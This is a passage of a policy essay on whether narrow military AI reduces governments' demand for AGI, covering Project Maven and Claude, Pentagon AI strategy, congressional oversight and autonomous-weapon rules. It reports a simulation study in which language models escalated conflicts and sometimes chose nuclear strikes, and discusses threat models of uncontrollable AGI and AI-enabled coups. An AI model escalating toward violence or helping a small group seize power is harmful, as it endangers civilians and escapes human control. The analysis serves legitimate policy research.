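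Speed could help more, for example by coordinating swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences. But enemies adapt to new weapons, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jammers and nets. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that the supply of replacements would limit what an AGI could achieve. Weisiger adds that many of the benefits of speed will be available well before AGI. The substitution argument depends most on this claim. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political success. The United States had enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the governments it wanted.

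Weisiger concludes that policymakers who agree with him will have little reason to rush. He says he can't judge how soon AGI might arrive, and his argument is weakest if it arrives so suddenly that enemies have no time to adapt.

### An illustrative sum

The argument depends on how much of general AI's military value narrow tools already supply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general AI programme costs a government 5 and adds military strength worth 8, a net gain of 3. If narrow tools already supply 6 of that 8, the programme adds only 2, and the government loses 3 by building it.

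Now suppose the government would lose 100 if a rival got AGI first, and its own programme cuts the chance of this by five percentage points. That reduction is worth 5 on average, so the programme is worthwhile again (2 + 5 − 5 = 2). The narrow tools are as good as before, but the programme now also reduces the risk of a large loss. The government should build it whenever it cuts that risk by more than three percentage points.

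| Situation | Military value added | Value of reducing the rival's chance | Expected loss from losing control | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good narrow tools | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | +3 |
| Good narrow tools | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| Good narrow tools; a rival's AGI would cost 100 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +2 |
| Good narrow tools; a rival's AGI would cost 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| Good narrow tools; a rival's AGI would cost 100; the programme has a 4% chance of a disaster costing 100 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −2 |

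The substitution argument therefore fails when a government is sufficiently afraid of a rival's breakthrough, however good its narrow tools are. Tegmark and Aguirre would reply that the insurance is worthless, because if nobody can control AGI, the country that builds it first loses 100 too. Tegmark also expects an American race for AGI to guarantee a Chinese one, so the programme might not reduce the rival's chance of a breakthrough at all. These are good replies, but they will persuade only a government that doubts it can control what it builds.

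According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a supporter of racing has to assume both that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that someone else is racing or soon will be. Without such an advantage, losing the race would be much less frightening. A government can't easily check whether others are racing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

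### The case for a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the strongest case that the loss could be as large as 100. They focus mainly on superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, because it could speed up every later military invention. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made AI progress only ten times faster overall, a country could fit a decade of development into a year. If a rival began the same process six months later, the leader would already be more than four years ahead.

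General AI might produce a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, sensors that reveal submarines, a way to find every mobile nuclear launcher, or a missile defence that stops retaliation. A country that could escape nuclear retaliation would have what Hendrycks and his co-authors call a "strategic monopoly". Its rivals' narrow tools, even excellent ones, might be little use against weapons several decades more advanced.

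The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs almost simultaneously, without having tested the whole plan. If the enemy kept 200 warheads in separate places and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13% (0.99^200), and an average of two would survive.

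The defender can make this even harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. It can also build weapons that could get around a missile defence, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories and trained crews. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this, saying that even if a superintelligence designed a missile defence, how fast a country could build it may depend on the industry it already has.

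Fearon's argument is persuasive for countries with well-protected nuclear weapons, but less reassuring for a country without them, or in a dispute over territory that neither side would risk a nuclear war to keep. He concedes that an AGI that could disable an enemy's military communications while protecting its own might greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while.

Governments will also act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller emphasises in his paper for the collection. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, officials believe that AGI would greatly strengthen weapons research and hacking, so the first country to build it might be able to knock an adversary's nuclear arsenal offline. An official who believes this will use 100 in the calculation, even if 20 is closer to the truth.

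Fear can also make a government accept a greater risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of 10% or more if the alternative was falling behind.

They don't recommend racing, though. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to a monopoly, with cyberattacks on its training runs or, if necessary, missile strikes on its data centres. A frightened government could therefore choose sabotage instead of racing. If spying and sabotage cost 1 and also cut the rival's chance by five points, they are worth a net 4, compared with 2 for a general AI programme. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war.

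Defensive tools could reduce the harm from a rival's breakthrough, even if they don't make one less likely. Fearon recommends backup communications and more secure control systems, and Aguirre's provably secure software would also help. If these measures cut the possible loss from 100 to 20, a general AI programme would no longer be worthwhile. This may be the best way for narrow AI to weaken the incentive to build general AI, because it works even if a government still fears a rival's breakthrough.

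### Could narrow AI increase the demand for general AI?

A general model can write a drone's software, label its training images and rank the objects that Maven detects. Maven's reported capacity rose about fivefold after the Pentagon added language models. If general AI makes existing tools this much more productive, it may be worth more to an army that has good tools than to one that has none.

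Tegmark and Aguirre could reply that people still direct these models and that many of the models count as tool AI. This is a reasonable defence of buying any one model. But an armed force that benefits from one model will probably want a more capable one, and may never reach an obvious point to stop upgrading.

Cost might favour general models too. For example, an army might spend $500 million on 50 narrow systems at $10 million each, but only $300 million if it paid $200 million for access to a general model and $2 million to adapt it to each job. Some of the saving would disappear if testers had to check 50 uses of a model whose abilities are hard to foresee. Armies would still need small programs for some jobs, because a very large model won't run on the $100 guidance module of a drone that has lost its radio link.

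Success with narrow AI also pays for things that general AI needs. A popular targeting program helps officials win larger AI budgets, and they can reuse its data centres and chips when the software changes. If a government has already bought most of this equipment, a general programme might cost only 1 unit more instead of 5, so it would be worthwhile even if it added only 2 units of value. However, drones and data centres compete for money, and labelled pictures of tanks are of limited use for training a general model. Chips are much easier to reuse than such data, and computing infrastructure makes up about four-fifths of the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and command networks.

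In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern raises a different objection, arguing that users will prefer AI that acts for itself and that those who refuse it will fall behind their competitors in markets and war. If finding a target takes 50 minutes and an officer takes 10 to approve it, software that cuts the search to one minute reduces the total from 60 minutes to 11, and approval now takes up 91% of it. The better the tool becomes, the larger the share of the remaining time an army can save by removing the officer. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how to use their computing power.

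This is a serious problem for tool AI as a policy, especially under the older definition that excludes agents. It is weaker evidence that armies will want AGI, because a drone can choose and attack a target by itself and still be useless for anything else.

### Companies have their own reasons

Even if every army preferred narrow tools, companies would have reasons to build AGI. A system that could replace office workers would have customers in almost every industry, whereas a program that recognises tanks has few. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that commercial incentives will strongly influence which abilities AI develops, because private companies play a leading role at the frontier. Users also want AI that acts more independently, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

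Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. RAND (2026) similarly separates the race to develop AGI from the race to gain military power from AI. A government could compete hard in the military race and show little interest in AGI, while companies in the same country did the opposite.

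The companies' race involves far more money. By early 2025, Goldman Sachs was projecting about a trillion dollars of spending on AI data centres over the next few years. Spread over five years, that would be $200 billion a year, more than three times that Pentagon request. Many of the data centres will serve ordinary customers, but companies can also train more general models on the same kind of chips.

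Some people who fear AGI are fairly relaxed about military AI. They think military engineers mostly teach drones to fly straight and recognise camouflaged tanks, while AI companies work on the abilities that could make AGI dangerous, such as automated research, manipulation and long-term planning. They also doubt that existing drones would matter much to a hostile superintelligence, because it could build its own.

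This describes Project Maven in 2017 well. It is less accurate now that armed forces use language models, and Hendrycks and colleagues want them to use AI for hacking too. But companies would probably have developed most of these abilities without military customers. So even if the substitution argument is right about armed forces, AGI might arrive at about the same time unless governments also restrain companies, as Tegmark's safety standards would.

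### A sudden private lead

An army that keeps to narrow tools may be vulnerable if a company's general AI suddenly speeds up weapons development. *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, describes this danger. If technology advanced 30 times as fast as it has recently, an army that took three years to buy new equipment would be about 90 years out of date. Davidson suggests that such a gap might let someone defeat the American military with about $10 billion, a hundredth of its annual budget. A large company could afford that, and a faction within a government might be able to as well.

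Both the thirtyfold speed-up and the hundredfold saving are guesses. Building thousands of advanced weapons would still take factories, which are hard to hide, and the army's nuclear weapons would still work. But a cyberattack needs much less equipment. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that senior people in AI projects or governments could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons development, and use them to take power.

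Davidson proposes making military purchasing much faster, perhaps by automating it. He also suggests delaying rapid technological progress until purchasing is fast and safe, and watching for anyone secretly building weapons. He acknowledges that faster purchasing conflicts with many people's instinct to keep advanced AI out of the military for as long as possible.

It also gives governments a reason, unrelated to foreign rivals, to want general AI. Good narrow tools would not remove this reason, and a government satisfied with them might pay too little attention to what its own companies were building. Forethought recommends more modest remedies, in which AI projects share their most advanced systems with several parties and governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A government could do both without its own AGI programme, but its officials would need to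 understand what the companies' best models can do.

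## What have governments done about general AI since adopting narrow AI?

The Pentagon began using a large language model in Project Maven seven years after the project started, so there is now some history for testing the argument that good narrow AI replaces general AI. If that argument is right, a government's interest in general models should fall as its narrow systems spread, but it should rise if narrow AI instead leads governments towards general AI.

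A government can show interest in general AI by buying a general-purpose model, preparing for an AGI that someone else might build, or trying to build one itself. Tegmark and Aguirre mainly want to prevent AGI from being built, so a chatbot contract is weak evidence against their argument. So far the United States has bought general-purpose models quickly, prepared for AGI slowly, and announced no programme to build one.

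### What Claude added to Maven

In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified government networks. Anthropic was the first frontier company (a developer of the most capable models) to work on such networks, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Claude then supplied the Maven Smart System's language abilities.

Maven's users can ask questions in ordinary English, analyse documents they upload and set up assistants for particular jobs. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, which is usually a slow process. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition software.

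Suppose image recognition software has detected lorries at 40 sites over a month. A language model might search those records and find that lorries gather at one site the night before each missile launch. An analyst would still have to check whether this was a coincidence. But the model could not have found the pattern without the narrow software's detections, so good image recognition made the general model more useful.

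An unnamed official told Manson that the fivefold gain from language models was in addition to a tenfold increase in targeting speed from image recognition. Neither figure measures accuracy.

Claude's exact role in the Iran war is less clear. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, which carries a Washington Post report, describes Maven, with Claude built in, as helping to find targets and rank them in real time. The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon reportedly used AI to evaluate whether attacks on particular targets would be legal. This was presumably a language model, since image recognition can't evaluate legality, but the Brennan Center does not name one. The military also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president.

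### Contracts with the frontier companies

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The four companies, which included Anthropic, could receive at most $800 million in total, less than the nearly $1.3 billion limit on Palantir's Maven contract. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so the Pentagon was paying for access to models that they were developing anyway rather than funding an AGI programme.

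In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on how it could use Claude. This accidentally tested the substitution argument. If narrow tools had been good enough, officials could have removed Claude and gone back to the 2023 version of Maven, which had image recognition and a map. Instead, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks.

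Replacing Claude was slow because engineers have to integrate each model with heavily protected systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one supplier and never would be again. CSIS found it unclear which of the new suppliers' models, if any, would work inside Maven.

The Pentagon's response is better evidence than the contracts alone, because the Pentagon had a reason to stop using language models but chose to buy more. It may have been reluctant to take away a tool that staff had grown used to, as organizations often are. Nothing in the response suggests that officials wanted AGI.

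### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy sets up seven projects, each of which must give a first demonstration within six months (Department of War, 2026).

| Project | Purpose | Kind of AI named |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI | Not specified |
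| Agent Network | Help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes | AI agents |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of war | Not specified |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Not specified |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more flexible | Not specified |
| GenAI.mil | Give AI to three million military and civilian staff | Leading commercial models |
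| Enterprise Agents | Change how office work is done | AI agents |

At least three of the seven depend on general-purpose models. The largest by number of users is GenAI.mil, which Hegseth had launched in December 2025 with models from companies such as Google and xAI (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The Pentagon has since started a 180-day pilot that places technical experts with operational units to help the units use it (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*).

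Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive internal rules that cause delays, but not laws. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI's behaviour matches what people want from it.

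This fits poorly with the substitution argument, which assumes that armed forces put control first. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), gives that assumption more support. In it, he ordered agencies to ensure that their AI is steerable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. But he also told them to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". Officials seem to want both control and speed, and it is hard to tell from the documents which they would put first.

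The timetable for testing suggests that the Pentagon is, for now, adopting AI models faster than it is assessing them. Congress gave it until June 2027 to finish a standard way of assessing its models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems it uses, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). If a supplier released a new model every three months and the Pentagon installed each one within 30 days, the Pentagon could install about eight in the two years between Hegseth's strategy and the second deadline. It may test new models in other ways in the meantime.

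Hegseth's interest in general models partly continued earlier policy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had also emphasised rapid adoption of commercial frontier models. By then, the Pentagon had used narrow AI in Maven for six years and ChatGPT had been available for several months, so either could have contributed to that emphasis.

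Neither Hegseth's strategy nor Trump's memorandum mentions AGI. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in September 2026. Official language has since become a poor guide to the government's ambitions for AGI. The new term will suddenly appear much more often in government documents, even where officials are buying the same image classifiers as before.

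### A committee to prepare for AGI

Congress has been more explicit about general AI. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar committee in July 2025, called the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

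The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its members must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and write a policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than any that exist. They must also consider how commanders could override such systems, whether rivals are pursuing AGI and how to defend against it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the text, which does not define AGI, although an earlier draft did.

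Congress required the Pentagon to create the committee by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the Pentagon had done so, or that the committee had met, by June 30, and there seems to have been none since. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either event, so the committee may be working without public notice. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

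Even an active committee would be limited, because Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will leave the work to subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the difficult disagreements. They also see value in the 11 months between the report and the committee's end in December 2027, because members could use that time to put their findings into practice if Congress keeps asking about them.

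Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. In his letter (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026), he suggests that the members study whether AI could improve itself so quickly that one country gained a lasting lead. This fear makes a rival's breakthrough look so dangerous in the arguments for racing, and having good image recognition does not reduce it.

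A House proposal came closer to an AGI programme. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that the Pentagon set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" and assess the value of running its own secure project to develop AGI. The assessment would have covered the project's size, location, staff and protection against Chinese spies. But this was only one representative's amendment, offered in June 2026, and Harrigan requested an assessment, not money to start building.

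Preparing for AGI can also look the same as buying narrow AI. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that if AGI makes clever designs plentiful, factories, test ranges and battlefield data will become scarce. He wants the military to build up drone production now, even though the software that flies drones is imperfect, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. A government that buys thousands of simple drones may therefore want AGI or have no interest in it.

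### China and Poland

China's published plans emphasize using AI more than building AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The plan's targets are for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Because the plan is mainly civilian, it provides little direct evidence of what the army wants.

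Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, have both described AGI as their company's goal. The government may not need its own AGI programme if it expects companies like these to try to build it, much as the Pentagon buys from American companies that are trying to build AGI for their own reasons.

The Chinese army has also shown interest in general models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen of its tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. Tenders show what units hoped to buy, but not what they received or whether it worked. Still, the Chinese army's interest resembles the American pattern, in which an army that already uses narrow AI for targeting adds a commercial language model.

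American lawmakers treat China's intentions as an open question. Banks asked how Chinese officials think about AGI, whether they are aiming for AI that rapidly improves itself, and whether the United States could detect a secret data centre. He also wrote that DeepSeek's progress had surprised much of the American national security community. His questions are a reason to distrust confident public claims that China is racing to AGI or has decided not to, though they do not show what the intelligence agencies know.

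Poland, a middle power, has signed a contract for Maven, a military AI system, but is not known to have an AGI programme. The substitution argument predicts this, but the cost of frontier models explains it at least as well, since few countries could afford to compete with the largest American and Chinese companies.

Poland's purchase may include general as well as narrow AI. Palantir offers language models from several companies through the same software that connected Claude to Maven, so a customer can add one without developing anything, but it is unclear whether the Polish version includes one. Countries that depend on foreign suppliers may choose between narrow and general AI partly by deciding which features to switch on.

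### How general models behave in simulated crises

An early experiment suggested that general models could give dangerous advice in a crisis, which might give governments a reason to hold back from using them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional countries. In each simulation, the same model ran all eight. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences, and all the countries then had to respond to them.

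The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: one began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. All five escalated conflicts to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old. No human teams played the same scenarios, so the experiment can't show that people would have been more careful.

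Vincent cites research suggesting that AI models acting as military decision-makers are biased towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes when time is short. This should worry the Pentagon in particular. One of its main reasons for buying AI is to make decisions faster than its enemies, so it would be using the models under the time pressure that may make them least reliable.

The models in the simulations acted on their own, while an officer using Maven can reject what the software proposes. But a language model that drafts the options still influences the decision. If it offers an officer three responses to a missile test and all three are strikes, she can reject them all, but it has not shown her the options of waiting or calling the other side. Models that escalate too readily can also mislead planners who use them in wargames to predict how an enemy will behave. The planners may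 conclude that the enemy is more aggressive than it is and recommend striking first.

None of this seems to have slowed American purchases. It may have affected how commanders use the models, but the public record does not show whether it has.

### What would have happened without narrow AI?

The American record better fits the idea that narrow AI leads to general models than the idea that it replaces them. Narrow AI spread, with Maven growing from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the Pentagon gave general models to most of its staff and brought in eight more companies for its classified networks.

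But general models also improved greatly in those years, which could have increased the Pentagon's interest even without Maven. Suppose officials' interest, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 20 in 2023 to 60 in 2026. If it would have reached 80 without Maven, then Maven reduced it by 20. If it would have reached only 40, Maven raised it by 20. The published record would look the same in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

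GenAI.mil suggests that better models mattered a lot. It is meant for three million people, about 30 times as many as use Maven, and most of them have no part in choosing targets. An accountant on a naval base probably wants a chatbot for the same reasons as any other accountant. The case for Maven's influence is stronger in targeting, where the language model works on detections from narrow software.

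The absence of an announced AGI programme is also hard to interpret. Officials may be satisfied with narrow tools, as Tegmark and Aguirre hope. They may doubt that AGI is close, or expect companies to build it at no cost to the defence budget. A secret programme is also possible, since both Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum have classified annexes, though a project on the scale of the companies' data centres would be hard to hide.

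A comparison within the Pentagon might answer part of the question. Five combatant commands were due to receive Maven before the rest. With data on each command's use of general models unrelated to targeting, researchers could check whether commands with longer experience of Maven used such models more or less than the others. They would have to allow for the fact that the Pentagon probably gave Maven to the busiest commands first. Even a clear result would concern the use of existing models, and would be little evidence of whether a government with good narrow AI would still want to build AGI.

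## Who checks lethal AI inside a country?

Before American troops can use a new autonomous weapon, lawyers must review it, engineers must test it and, unless it is exempt, senior officials must approve it. Other rules limit how troops use it, investigators may look into its mistakes, and Congress and the courts can intervene. Software that recommends targets faces far fewer of these checks, although it played a much larger part than autonomous weapons in the American campaign against Iran.

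Most of the American rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. American officials have said the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

### Legal review and testing

The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires lawyers to check that each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They review the weapon in general, not a particular attack. For a drone that searches for tanks, they would need to know where the army plans to use it and would need reliable test results showing how often it mistakes buses for tanks, because an error rate that is acceptable over an empty desert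 may be unlawful over a city.

Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work.

The directive requires failures to be rare enough to be "acceptable" while the weapon still does its job, but it sets no numerical threshold and leaves officials to decide what counts as acceptable. Even a modest standard can take a lot of testing to prove. A drone that attacks the wrong thing 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake (0.99^300). Testers who want to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% therefore need about 300 flawless trials, or about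 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. Trials in sunshine also reveal little about how the drone will perform in fog.

The Pentagon's operational testing office sets standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of the largest programmes. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Testing would continue, because the armed services do much of it themselves, but fewer people outside the services would check it. Congress has protected a small part of this work. The defence secretary must give Congress a formal certification before eliminating certain teams that test systems by trying to hack them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*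 (2026).

### Senior approval and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before full development begins, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before service. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

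The exemptions are broad:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for tanks and attacks them | Yes | Yes, unless waived |
| Drone that homes in on a tank its pilot chose | Yes | No |
| Supervised system that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Landmine | No | No |
| Autonomous cyberweapon | No | No |
| Software that only recommends targets to an officer | Largely not | No |

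A weapon's category can depend on how troops use it. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view. If the crew fired the same missile into a crowded area and let it home in on whatever it detected, it would be hard to say that a person had selected the target.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive senior approval in cases of "urgent military need". Officials must still test the weapon and review its legality, but urgent need is most likely in a war, when they have the least time to do either properly.

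It is unclear how often officials have used the approval process. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had granted waivers. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons it was reviewing, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but no official statement that it had not.

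The directive may soon change. In June, President Trump ordered an update as part of an effort to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The update was due in early September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, and whether it met the deadline is unclear.

Democratic Senator Gallego warned Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). His office says he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether enemies might deliberately cause accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For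 Debate*).

### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems", so it largely leaves out Maven. Yet Maven arguably fits the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which includes one that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks targets already selected. Maven does both, but the Pentagon has usually applied the policy to aircraft and munitions. Even the broader definition that Bondar and Mande propose would leave out a system that only makes recommendations and waits for an officer's approval.

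That leaves a large gap, because if Maven did recommend the school in Minab as a target, as Bloomberg's sources say, the directive would not have required a senior official to approve Maven first. Just Security says the wider debate has also concentrated on autonomous weapons, although other military uses of AI can harm civilians too.

The 2026 defence act may partly fill the gap by requiring the Pentagon to create a new standard for assessing AI models. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) says the standard must cover performance, testing, security, documentation and ethical principles, with the level of assessment depending on the risk of each use. Congress set no minimum score, so the Pentagon could comply and still accept a mediocre model.

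Congress requires assessments only of "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions. Maven easily meets the user minimum, but a program that 40 officers use to choose targets would not, even if it influenced thousands of strikes. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems could have only a few users. A threshold based on the number of strikes a system influences would cover such a program, but officials would have to keep good enough records to count those strikes.

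### Rules in use and records of mistakes

Once a weapon is in service, commanders must use it within the limits of its testing, the law of war and their own rules of engagement. The weapon's design must also let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This phrase has no formal definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. Someone defending a ship against 20 missiles has seconds to act, while someone planning an attack on a bridge may have weeks.

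Human judgment in this sense does not require a human to control each attack. An officer can study an area, decide that only enemy tanks are likely to be there and launch a drone that chooses which tank to hit. The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, though that may be American practice. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

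If an attack goes wrong, investigators need to know what the software detected, what it recommended and what the operator did. The directive calls for data that staff can audit, and for monitoring after a weapon enters service. But the Pentagon investigates its own mistakes and decides what to publish. The Minab inquiry shows how slow these investigations can be, and cuts to civilian-protection staff have left fewer people to learn from the results.

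### What Congress can require

Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the 2026 act, it must also report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. These reports come after the decision, so a weapon could be in use for weeks before Congress hears about it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring updates when a waiver lasts longer than expected, since an open-ended one could otherwise go unnoticed for years.

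The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go further by putting the existing review process into law and requiring weapons to have a way for people to intervene or take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how a system selected its targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. Recording near misses would help investigators, because a drone that locks on to a bus but runs out of power before hitting it has the same fault as one that kills the passengers. The bill would also give the testing office more work while the Pentagon is proposing to cut that office's budget.

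The committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its version would ban AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but it leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. A person could therefore decide to launch but choose from targets ranked by software.

A law would be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Senator Mark Kelly's amendment on human oversight would, if it became law, effectively override Trump's order to update the policy. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The House version is less specific, and gives the Pentagon a year to write a new policy that identifies which people are responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping each use of force. The Senate text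 does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them.

A detailed law may also become outdated as technology changes. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy could be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that strict rules could expire after a year or two, forcing Congress to reconsider them. But if Congress then failed to agree on a replacement, the protection would disappear.

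The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Sen. Slotkin's office argues that certain command decisions are too consequential for machines, however well AI performs. If that is right, better technology is no reason to let limits on AI's role in those decisions expire.

The bill was still pending in late October. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits. Four days later, Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, described Hegseth's initiatives to adopt drones and AI faster while Congress considered safeguards.

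### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic tried to impose limits as a supplier by seeking assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) traces the tension over these conditions to the military's use of AI in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. According to the Arms Control Association, Hegseth had already ordered a policy in January on what suppliers must accept about how their models are deployed.

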